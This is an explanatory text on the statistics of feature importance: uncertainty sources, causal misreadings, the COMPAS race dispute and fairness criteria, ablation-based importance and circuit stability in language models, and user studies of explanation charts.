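A permutation importance score is uncertain because the shuffle is random, the test set is a finite sample, and training on different data would have produced a different model. These three sources can add very different amounts of uncertainty. Suppose an analyst in the small example trains a linear regression on 100 rows, computes the scores on another 100 rows and averages them over ten shuffles. The table gives the approximate standard deviation that each source would cause on its own, for scores with a true value of 2.

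| Source of uncertainty | $X_1$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffles (average of ten) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Finite test set | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Retraining on new data | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The scikit-learn function for permutation importance repeats the shuffle and returns all the results, so analysts often draw error bars from their spread. These bars reflect only the variation from shuffling, which is the first row of the table and the smallest of the three sources here. More shuffles shorten the bars without reducing the other two sources. Averaging over all possible shuffles, as Fisher and colleagues do, removes the shuffling variation entirely.

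Intervals based on the losses of individual test rows also account for the finite test set. But according to Molnar and colleagues, the existing intervals and tests for permutation importance assumed a fixed model and so left out the variation from retraining. Retraining is by far the largest source of variation in the score of $X_1$, because small changes in the training data shift weight between $X_1$ and $X_2$. An error bar that left it out would make the scores of $X_1$ and $X_3$ look equally reliable.

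The omission is harmless when auditing one particular model, but when the goal is to study the data, Molnar and colleagues advise computing the scores on several retrained models. They give the example of a forest trained on 100 rows with ten features, one of which has no effect on the target. A single partial dependence curve can suggest that this feature has an effect, and repeating the analysis with new data and new forests shows how much the curve varies. *xplainfi* cites a 2025 recommendation by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues to use 25 random splits, each using 90% of the rows for training.

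Testing more features also produces more false alarms. If an analyst tests 12 irrelevant features at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%. If all 808 features in the nanoparticle study were irrelevant, she should expect about 40 false alarms. *xplainfi* therefore recommends correcting the p-values. In exploratory work it is often enough to limit the expected share of false alarms among the features that pass the test, while confirmatory work calls for a stricter correction that limits the chance of any false alarm.

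Collecting more data shortens all these error bars, but it doesn't narrow the range over good models in the same way. With 10,000 training rows, the standard deviation from retraining falls to about 0.09 for $X_1$, yet the linear models with a loss of at most 1.2 still give it scores between 0 and 7.6. Short error bars can also surround the wrong value. Fisher and colleagues simulated a target with curved effects and fitted straight lines to it. As the curvature increased, ordinary intervals from resampling and refitting began to miss the true importance too often. Intervals based on the range over good models were two to four times as wide and stayed reliable at greater curvature, but they also failed when the curvature was strong. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals tightened around a biased result.

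## Reading a score as a cause or as evidence of bias

A feature can have a high importance score with a narrow margin of error, in an accurate model, and still have no effect on the target. The bicycle company wants to know what it could change to get more rentals, but its forest captures only which values tend to occur together. Molnar and colleagues list unjustified causal interpretations among the common pitfalls of these methods. Three small cases show how far importance and effect can differ even with the best possible model. All variables are Gaussian with mean 0, and each independent source of variation has variance 1 unless stated otherwise.

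### Advertising, grades and microphones

Suppose the company's advertising brings people to its app, and some of these visitors rent a bicycle. In suitable units, the number of visits $V$ depends on advertising $A$, and rentals $Y$ depend on visits:

$$V = A + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = V + \varepsilon_2.$$

An extra unit of advertising brings one extra unit of rentals on average. But adding advertising to a model that already uses the number of visits, $V$, doesn't improve its predictions. The best model is $f = v$, so the permutation, conditional and refit scores of advertising are all zero. A manager who stopped advertising because of these scores would lose rentals. Statisticians call $V$ a mediator because the effect of advertising passes through it. Raskutti and colleagues use a version of this example without noise to show that a cause can be conditionally irrelevant.

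The second case adapts an example from *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019). A teacher can estimate how long her students studied from their grades, but giving a student a few extra points won't change how long he studied. To compare the grade, a symptom of studying, with a cause, suppose that hours studied equal free time plus noise, and that the grade equals hours studied plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The best prediction of hours studied is then 0.2 times free time plus 0.8 times the grade. The formula for linear models gives a permutation importance of 0.08 for free time and 2.88 for the grade. The symptom scores 36 times as high as the cause because it reflects everything that influenced studying, including free time.

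In the third case, the target is a speaker's voice. One microphone records the voice plus background noise, $x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{disturbance}$, and a second records only the noise, $x_2 = \text{disturbance}$. The best model, $f = x_1 - x_2$, recovers the voice exactly. The second recording is unrelated to the voice, but its permutation importance is 2, and the best model's loss rises from 0 to 0.5 without it. A feature that a model uses to remove noise from another feature is called a suppressor. The correlation between the two recordings is enough to make this marginally irrelevant feature useful, without the interaction that XOR needed. In a laboratory, the suppressor might be the temperature of an instrument whose readings drift as it warms up. A researcher who saw the high score for temperature could easily conclude that it affects what she is measuring.

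| Feature | Change in the target if somebody raises the feature by 1 | Loss saved by the feature alone | Permutation importance | Refit importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| App visits | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Free time | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Grade | 0 | 1.78 | 2.88 | 0.80 |
| Voice and noise | 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| Noise only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |

### When statistical and causal irrelevance coincide

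Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature is marginally irrelevant exactly when it is causally irrelevant, under three conditions:

1. Randomisation: the feature's value is unrelated to how the target would turn out under any given value. Assigning the values by lot guarantees this.
2. Consistency: when a case has a certain value, its target is the one that would have resulted from setting that value.
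3. Positivity: every value of interest can occur in the experiment.

Under these conditions, the outcomes of cases with a given value show what would happen if every case had that value. If the company chose its advertising budget at random each day, an association between advertising and rentals would have to be an effect of the advertising. If the teacher assigned grades at random, the grades would no longer be associated with hours studied.

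The theorem concerns marginal association, which analysts can easily overlook when they study an experiment. Even if the company randomises its advertising, the refit score of advertising stays at zero if the model also includes the number of app visits. An analyst who ranked the features by refit or conditional importance could therefore discard a treatment that worked. The score for advertising alone, which is 1 in the table, doesn't have this problem.

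### When partial dependence shows an effect

Most datasets don't come from experiments, so analysts have to rely on assumptions about what causes what. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating effects without an experiment:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x)] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j = x, X_{-j}]\,\big].$$

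Here $\mathrm{do}(X_j = x)$ means that someone intervenes to set the feature to $x$. If the model predicts the average target for each combination of features, the inner expectation is the model's prediction, and the right-hand side is the partial dependence curve.

Pearl's formula gives the effect only if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. To check it, the analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The criterion has two parts:

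1. None of the other features is a direct or indirect effect of the feature under study.
2. The other features block every back-door path, which is a chain of arrows, pointing in any direction, that connects the feature to the target and begins with an arrow into the feature.

A back-door path usually indicates a common cause of the feature and the target. The analyst can block it by including the common cause in the model, but only if someone recorded it. Adding a feature can also create a misleading association. Suppose a school admits students who are talented or wealthy. Among its students, the less wealthy ones will tend to be more talented, even if talent and wealth are unrelated among applicants. Including admission as a feature in a model can have the same effect.

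Advertising fails the first part of the criterion because it affects app visits. Its partial dependence curve is flat, although its effect is 1. If the analyst removes app visits and retrains the model, the curve has the correct slope of 1. The curve for free time has a slope of 0.2 instead of 1 because the grade is an indirect effect of free time. The curve for the grade has a slope of 0.8 instead of 0, and adding features could not fix this because the target itself affects the grade.

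*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects on the model's prediction. A natural direct effect is the change in the prediction when one feature changes and all the others keep their earlier values. The flat curve for advertising is correct in this sense, but the manager needs the total effect, which includes the effect of the extra visits.

A feature's direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In the Boston housing data, houses further from the city's employment centres tend to be more expensive. Zhao and Hastie treat this as the total effect of distance, because the other recorded features are unlikely to determine where a district is. But when they varied distance in a random forest and held the other features fixed, predicted prices were highest close to the centres. People may pay more for a short journey to work, but other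 features of central districts, such as crime, may lower prices by a larger amount.

Zhao and Hastie also examined air pollution in these data. They assumed that pollution doesn't cause any of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. Under these assumptions, the partial dependence curves of three models suggested that prices hardly respond to pollution until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or whether it comes from a common cause that the data don't include.

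Zhao and Hastie name three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to justify the causal diagram, and a suitable plot, such as partial dependence or individual curves. Software can check only the first. They say that these plots can suggest causal hypotheses but shouldn't replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

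They also recall a medical case in which a causal misreading could have led to deaths. A model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care might have denied it to patients with asthma.

### ProPublica's regression

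The dispute over race and COMPAS, the secret risk score for defendants, is partly about whether a regression coefficient shows an effect of race. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported a statistical test that "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender. According to the report, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to be predicted to commit a future crime of any kind, and 77% more likely to be rated at higher risk of committing a violent one.

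ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, that predicted whether COMPAS had rated a defendant as medium or high risk instead of low. The features were race, sex, age, the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069.

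A coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.61. How much this changes the probability depends on the other features. The 45% relative increase applies to the regression's baseline defendant, a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and doesn't reoffend. His probability of a higher rating is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. With five prior offences, the probabilities are about 45% and 57%, a relative increase of 26%.

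The regression also sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), which assumes that age makes no difference within a band. If COMPAS gives higher scores to younger people within a band, and black defendants in that band are younger on average, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race.

### Subtracting the age term

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS depends on age. According to its documentation, the score is a weighted sum of two age variables and several subscales, such as past violence or problems with work and education. The documented formula has no term for race, and it gives age a constant weight, so the age term should be a straight line.

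Rudin and colleagues assumed that the score is a sum of separate terms and that only the age variables can lower it. They also assumed that, at most ages, the data include someone whose other terms are all at their minimum. Under these assumptions, the lowest score at each age reveals the age term. The lowest scores formed a curve, which for the general score fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

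They say that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but ProPublica's published table uses the three age bands, and so does their own replication of it. A version of their objection still applies. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages are in the same band, so the regression treats them alike, but the reconstructed age terms differ by about 0.34 points.

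Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age term from each defendant's score and trained models to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race as an input. The table shows the typical prediction error (root mean squared error).

| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
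| Linear regression | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

This comparison amounts to a refit importance for race. Adding race reduced the error by only 1.5% to 3%. Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

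### What the finding supports

The finding undermines the claim that ProPublica had isolated an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues, like Fisher and colleagues, found models of COMPAS that don't use race and are nearly as accurate as those that do. Rudin and colleagues point out that an accurate model that uses race therefore doesn't prove that COMPAS itself depends on race.

The same reasoning limits what Rudin and colleagues can conclude, since an accurate model without race doesn't prove that COMPAS is independent of race or its proxies. Their data lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. One missing item asks how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage, which they consider a proxy for socioeconomic status. If answers to such items differed greatly between the groups and strongly affected the score, adding race should have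 improved the predictions more than it did. This result is evidence against a large difference between the groups, but only among people with similar recorded histories.

A small drop in error can also accompany a noticeable difference in scores, because squared error depends on the square of the difference. If the race feature distinguished only two groups, the drop from 0.572 to 0.562 in the linear regression would imply an average gap of at least 0.21 points between otherwise similar defendants. For someone under 33, that is the same difference in score as being almost four years younger. The gap isn't negligible, though it could come from an unrecorded questionnaire item instead of race.

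The association that ProPublica reported held up when Rudin and colleagues prepared the data themselves and repeated the regression on 5,759 defendants. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.521, slightly larger than the original. They don't report the more direct test, which would keep ProPublica's regression but replace the age bands with a flexible curve. In their comparison, they also predicted the numerical score, whereas ProPublica predicted the risk category.

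They also object that ProPublica's regression includes whether a person later reoffended, which nobody could know when COMPAS produced the score. Including it makes sense for testing whether people who later behaved alike had received similar scores, but not for finding out what the formula uses.

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, can verify their hypotheses. Northpointe disputes ProPublica's analysis, and its representatives also commented on Rudin and colleagues' paper. Rudin and colleagues replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Publishing the formula would show how COMPAS uses age, but not whether its inputs act as proxies for race.

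### The separate dispute over error rates

ProPublica also compared error rates, which don't depend on the regression or its age bands. Among defendants who didn't reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. (This 45% is unrelated to the 45% from the regression.) Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. But medium and high ratings were about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with those ratings reoffended.

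*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder to ProPublica by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, states in its abstract that ProPublica's report relied on faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues show that error rates can differ by race even when a rule doesn't use race. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, who tend to be younger in these data. The gap for COMPAS was about 21 points. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether equal error rates are the right standard.

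### Why a score of zero doesn't show fairness

Correlated features can stand in for a protected attribute, such as race or sex, that the model doesn't use. Suppose two equally large groups apply for loans. In the first, 90% live in the north of a city, and in the second, 90% live in the south. A lender's model approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. Because the model doesn't use group membership, that feature's permutation importance and its mean absolute SHAP value with marginal filling are both zero. But the lender approves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

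Conditional filling reveals the connection. Knowing only an applicant's group changes the expected approval rate from 50% to 90% or 10%, so group membership gets a mean absolute SHAP of 0.20, compared with 0.34 for the neighbourhood. An auditor looking for stand-ins may therefore prefer conditional filling. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that people can also make scores and plots misleading on purpose.

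A positive score doesn't show unfairness either. Suppose an employer's test underrates half of the applicants by 10 points, although both halves are equally able. A model that adds 10 points to the underrated half's results predicts ability correctly. Group membership has a permutation importance of 50 in this model, which uses it like the second microphone, to remove a disturbance from another feature. If the model used only the raw results, the importance of group membership would fall to zero, but the model would rate half of the applicants 10 points too low.

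Which kind of zero matters depends on the definition of fairness. Raskutti and colleagues match common fairness criteria to different senses of irrelevance. Most of these concern the attribute's relation to the model's prediction, whereas loss-based importance scores concern how accurately the model predicts the target.

| Criterion | Requirement | Sense of irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The prediction is independent of the attribute | Marginal |
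| Equalised odds | The prediction is independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome | Conditional on the outcome |
| Equality of opportunity | The same, but only among people with a positive outcome | Conditional on one outcome |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar predictions | Functional, near a given person |
| Counterfactual fairness | Setting the attribute to another value leaves the distribution of predictions as it was | Causal |
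| Proxy fairness | A feature carries no information about the attribute beyond the other features | Conditional, with the attribute as the target |

The lender's model violates demographic parity, but it passes the functional test because changing only an applicant's group membership never changes the decision. This test captures only part of individual fairness, since any model that ignores group membership passes it, even if the model treats similar people from different neighbourhoods differently. Whether the model meets the causal criterion depends on why the groups live where they do. If group membership influences where people can live, changing it would change their neighbourhood and therefore the predictions, just as advertising changes rentals through app visits.

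The conditional importance scores don't test equalised odds, because they hold the other features fixed, while equalised odds holds the outcome fixed. ProPublica's comparison of error rates is relevant to equalised odds, and by those figures COMPAS fails the criterion, whatever weight its formula gives to race. Raskutti and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a model can't in general satisfy several fairness criteria at once.

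Like conditional scores, the proxy criterion can miss overlapping features. If the lender records both the postcode and the neighbourhood, and each determines the other, neither is flagged as a proxy, even though either one alone reveals which group 90% of the applicants belong to.

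## Importance scores for the parts of a neural network

Researchers who study how language models work internally rank the parts of a network much as others rank features. They ablate one part, meaning they overwrite its output while the model runs, and measure how much the model's predictions change on average over many texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) traces many of these researchers' techniques to work on feature importance, including Breiman's shuffling.

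Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a list of numbers called the residual stream (4,096 numbers in the open model Llama 3.1 8B), and a series of layers each add to this list. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, made of simple units called neurons, processes each token's list separately. Researchers also study directions, which are patterns across many of these numbers. Software can learn directions from recordings of a network's activity, and some seem to match a recognisable concept.

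GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 that researchers often use for this work, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model correctly completes with "John". To find out which parts matter for this, write $M(X)$ for the prediction on a text $X$, and $M_A(X, a)$ for the prediction when part $A$ outputs the value $a$ instead of its own. With a loss that is zero when two predictions agree, Li and Janson's score is

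$$\Delta_A = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big].$$

This score is another statistic of a function. It compares the altered prediction with the original one rather than with the right answer, so a part can score high even if it makes the model less accurate.

### What to put in a part's place

Two small models show how much the score depends on the replacement value. In the first, part $A$ has mean 5 and variance 1, and the output is $A + B$. In the second, $A$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the output is $A^2B$. In both, $B$ is independent of $A$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is squared error.

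| Replacement for $A$ | What the score measures | Score if the output is $A + B$ | Score if the output is $A^2B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | effect of $A$ producing no output | 26 | 1 |
| Dataset mean | effect of $A$ always producing its average output | 1 | 1 |
| Value from another input | effect of $A$ responding to the wrong input | 2 | 0 |
| Optimised constant | smallest possible loss without information from $A$ | 1 | 0 |

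In the sum, zero ablation gives a score of 26, mostly because it removes the constant 5, which the model always includes. Using a value from another input doubles the score from 1 to 2, for the same reason shuffling does. In the product, $A$ contributes no information because its sign makes no difference. But its mean is 0, a value it never takes, and replacing $A$ with that mean removes $B$ from the output.

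Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of false information "spoofing". They want a score that measures only deletion, so they choose the replacement constant that harms the predictions least. No other replacement that is independent of the text can give a lower loss, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, which can't be below the smallest of them. There is no formula for the best constant, so researchers search for it. The procedure in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts at the dataset mean and adjusts it in up to 1,000 steps.

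Li and Janson compared these scores for the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median part, the score from the optimised constant was 11% of the score from zero ablation, 33% of the score from mean ablation and 18% of the score from another input. By their reasoning, spoofing accounts for the rest of those three scores.

They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a part's value with its value on nearly the same sentence with different names, and so tests whether the part carries information about the names. Its ranking of the parts correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from the optimised constant, but at only 0.59 with the one from zero ablation. The counterfactual ranking isn't a ground truth either, because the new value still depends on the original sentence and can preserve useful information.

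The extrapolation that shuffling can cause is even harder to avoid inside a network. Li and Janson note that one can usually predict a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to it puts the network into a state that never occurs on real text. The remedies for features don't help much. A conditional redraw would nearly always return the old value, as it does for a feature with an exact copy, so almost every neuron would score near zero. Retraining the network without the part would produce a different network from the one the researchers want to explain. Using the optimised constant reduces the damage, but that constant can also be a value the part never takes.

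### When other parts compensate

A redundant feature has a refit score near zero because the retrained model can use its substitute. In a language model, other parts can compensate for a missing one even without retraining.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that each required a fact to complete, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The layers' contributions add up, so one can calculate how much each layer directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. McGrath and colleagues compared this direct effect with the drop in the logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts.

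For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the output. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

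An earlier hypothesis was that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. But this model was trained without dropout.

Two small networks from the same paper show why a score of zero is ambiguous. Both copy an input $u$ to a part $x$ and output $y = x + f$. In the first, $f$ is always $-x$, so the output is 0 for any value of $x$. In the second, $f$ is 0 if $x$ equals $u$, and $f$ equals $u$ otherwise. Here $x$ normally supplies the entire output, but if $x$ is set to 0, $f$ supplies it instead. The ablation score of $x$ is therefore zero in both networks.

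In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of factual prompts. They found partial compensation for many heads across 1 million tokens in Pythia-1B, a small open model, and also in other model families. The amount of compensation varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

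Perhaps 30% of the compensation happens without any other head or neuron changing its output. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%, the logit after ablation is $14.5 \times 1.02 = 14.79$, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda found cases where zero-ablating a head that had supported the correct token raised the token's logit through this rescaling alone.

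Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the contributions of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so a layer cancels a fifth of the previous contribution if the two are equally large. The pattern developed during training. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction.

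Ablating such a layer removes both its contribution and the correction that would have followed, which may explain some of the self-repair. This can't explain all of the self-repair, because researchers first noticed compensating heads in GPT-2 small, and GPT-2 doesn't have this pattern.

### How stable the findings are

A global score averages a part's effect over texts, and that effect can vary a lot from text to text. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for the connections between parts of GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across texts was often about half the mean. This much variation is manageable, since averaging over 100 texts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean. But exact scores take too long to compute for larger models, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients, the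 slopes of the model's output. The standard deviation of these estimates across texts often exceeded their mean.

Researchers then typically keep the connections with the highest scores and call the result a circuit, a small subnetwork that supposedly performs the task. A small difference between two scores can therefore determine whether a connection is kept. Méloux and colleagues resampled the texts and repeated the search in three models on three tasks. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest requiring 80% before calling a circuit stable.

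The replacement value also affects the circuit. For a task about years in a version of Llama 3.2, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 connections when they used the dataset mean. When they used values from altered texts, they found 16 connections, and the overlap of 0.571 (16/28) implies that all 16 were among the 28. When they also combined the scores across texts by taking the median instead of the sum, they found 10 connections, only three of which were among the 28.

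Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published work on GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence as the Mary and John example. Fewer than half produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ so much in size. Some had 10 connections and others 10,000, and a circuit of 10 can overlap by at most 1% with a circuit of 1,000. A fairer test is whether two circuits of equal size both lie mainly in the early, middle or late layers. They differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about where the model performs the task, but a single analysis is weak evidence.

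Some of the disagreement is real variation in how the model works. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for differently worded versions of the same grammar task. The circuits for two groups of wordings had almost no overlap. A circuit based on average scores may therefore describe neither group well, just as a flat partial dependence curve can hide opposite effects. Wu and colleagues also improved the gradient-based estimate of the scores, which made circuits from different samples of texts at least as similar as before, and often more so.

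Another response is to report the uncertainty. *CIRCUS* (2026) records how often each connection appears across a range of settings, which separates a stable core from connections that depend on the analyst's choices. The method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) leaves out borderline parts, and its circuits for 100 image categories had an average overlap of 0.97 across runs that differed only in their random seeds. This result doesn't address the disagreement between settings that Mahale found.

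### A dead salmon and a random network

A stable result can still have little to do with what a network learned. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in some regions because it didn't correct for the large number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many of its methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

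The paper proposes applying each method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised versions of it. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ measures how well the explanation fits the trained network, and $T_b$ how well the corresponding explanation fits random network $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Comparing against them takes little extra compute for methods that analyse a finished network, because the random networks don't need training.

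The paper's own experiments concern probes, simple models that predict a property of the text from a network's internal values. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether the review was positive better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The words themselves reveal much about their parts of speech, and some of this information survives random layers.

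These experiments don't test ablation scores. For circuits, the paper cites earlier studies that found many incompatible explanations of the same small network, and found explanations of random networks too. These results cast doubt on the claim that a part of a network performs a particular step of a task, so that claim needs a comparison with random networks. They don't make the part's ablation score wrong, because overwriting part of a random network can change its output.

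The paper answers the possible objection that better methods will solve these problems without more statistics by pointing out that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies. It exempts exploratory work, which only generates hypotheses. It also finds Bordt and colleagues' view that explanations are descriptive statistics too narrow for claims such as "this component implements this step", because testing them requires an intervention.

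### Where the parallel ends

A researcher can set any head to any value and run the model again, whereas the data scientist with the bicycle data can't change the season to see what happens to rentals. McGrath and colleagues describe this as almost the opposite of most causal research. They know the network's causal structure down to each parameter and can intervene as often as they like, but there are a huge number of parameters, with no obvious meaning. An ablation score is therefore a causal effect on the model's output, for the chosen texts and replacement value. It doesn't require the assumptions about common causes that are needed to read partial dependence causally, but it isn't evidence about causes in the world that the texts describe.

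Further interventions can also resolve questions that ablation leaves open. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two parts $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Setting either part alone to 0 never changes the output, because the other part still copies $X$, so both have an ablation score of zero. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces the model perfectly, as does one containing only $B$. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help in choosing between them.

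Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which can't happen in a circuit that contains only $B$. The same experiment on $B$ rules out the circuit that contains only $A$, so the correct circuit must contain both. We can't answer such a question from data with two identical columns. The right experiment is easy to find in this tiny network, but a backup pathway in a large language model may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an open problem.

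## What readers need to know to interpret the scores

Bordt and colleagues expect explanations of models to help mainly experts, because they consider such explanations at least as complex as the experimental design and statistical tests that universities teach. For example, the reader of a SHAP chart has to know whether the software queried the model on combinations of values that never occur, and what that would mean for the scores.

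Researchers with a human-centred view disagree. Liao and Varshney, whom Bordt and colleagues cite as proponents, hold that people need explanations to trust and adopt AI, so designers should fit explanations to their users. A related idea is that explanations of a model should resemble the reasons people give for their own behaviour. Bordt and colleagues reply that this resemblance is superficial and that a single statistic is unlikely to capture anything as broad as trust, but they agree that designers should start from questions people actually have.

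### An explanation that needs no statistics

Bordt and colleagues make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants whose income plus twice their savings is at least 60,000 euros. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and savings of 5,000 is 10,000 short. She can understand without any training that 5,000 more in savings would have got her the loan.

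The applicant would have been accepted with either 5,000 euros more in savings or 10,000 more in income, so somebody had to choose which change to mention. A common rule is to pick the smallest change, which in euros is the one in savings. The analyst could instead compare each change with how much applicants typically differ. If incomes typically differ by 20,000 and savings by 5,000, the income change is half the typical difference and the savings change is all of it, so the explanation would mention income. The applicant could understand either explanation without knowing that somebody had made this choice.

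A counterfactual explanation applies to only one person. It doesn't show which features the model relies on across all applicants, so it can't replace a global score.

### Misreading the chart

People can misread an importance chart. They can also read it correctly without knowing which assumption its meaning depends on, or know the assumption but be unable to check it. All three problems appear in user studies, although most of those studies tested explanations of single predictions.

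*Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eight specialists in business processes, four of whom also knew machine learning. The specialists used three kinds of plot to give advice on invented cases, such as whether a patient with a fracture should have rehabilitation. Two kinds showed SHAP values, and the third showed the average outcome for each value of a feature.

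Most of the specialists struggled with the plots at first but then worked them out, though some needed the interviewer's help with particular points. The order of the features on the vertical axis had no meaning, but two specialists thought it showed importance and another thought it was chronological. Rizzi and colleagues had mislabelled the SHAP values as correlations, and one participant asked what they were correlated with. Another saw that the absence of rehabilitation had contributed −0.15 to a prediction, and wondered whether rehabilitation would then contribute +0.85. The SHAP value for its absence doesn't show what its presence would contribute. Four specialists, two of whom knew machine learning, made a correct decision after looking at only the last point of a plot that they should have read as a whole, so a correct decision is weak evidence that somebody understood the plot.

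*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested 46 people with technical backgrounds and experience in machine learning or data science. Of these, 22 saw SHAP charts and 24 saw charts from LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions near a single case. The charts explained a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because participants in a pilot had relied on their existing beliefs about features such as the crime rate.

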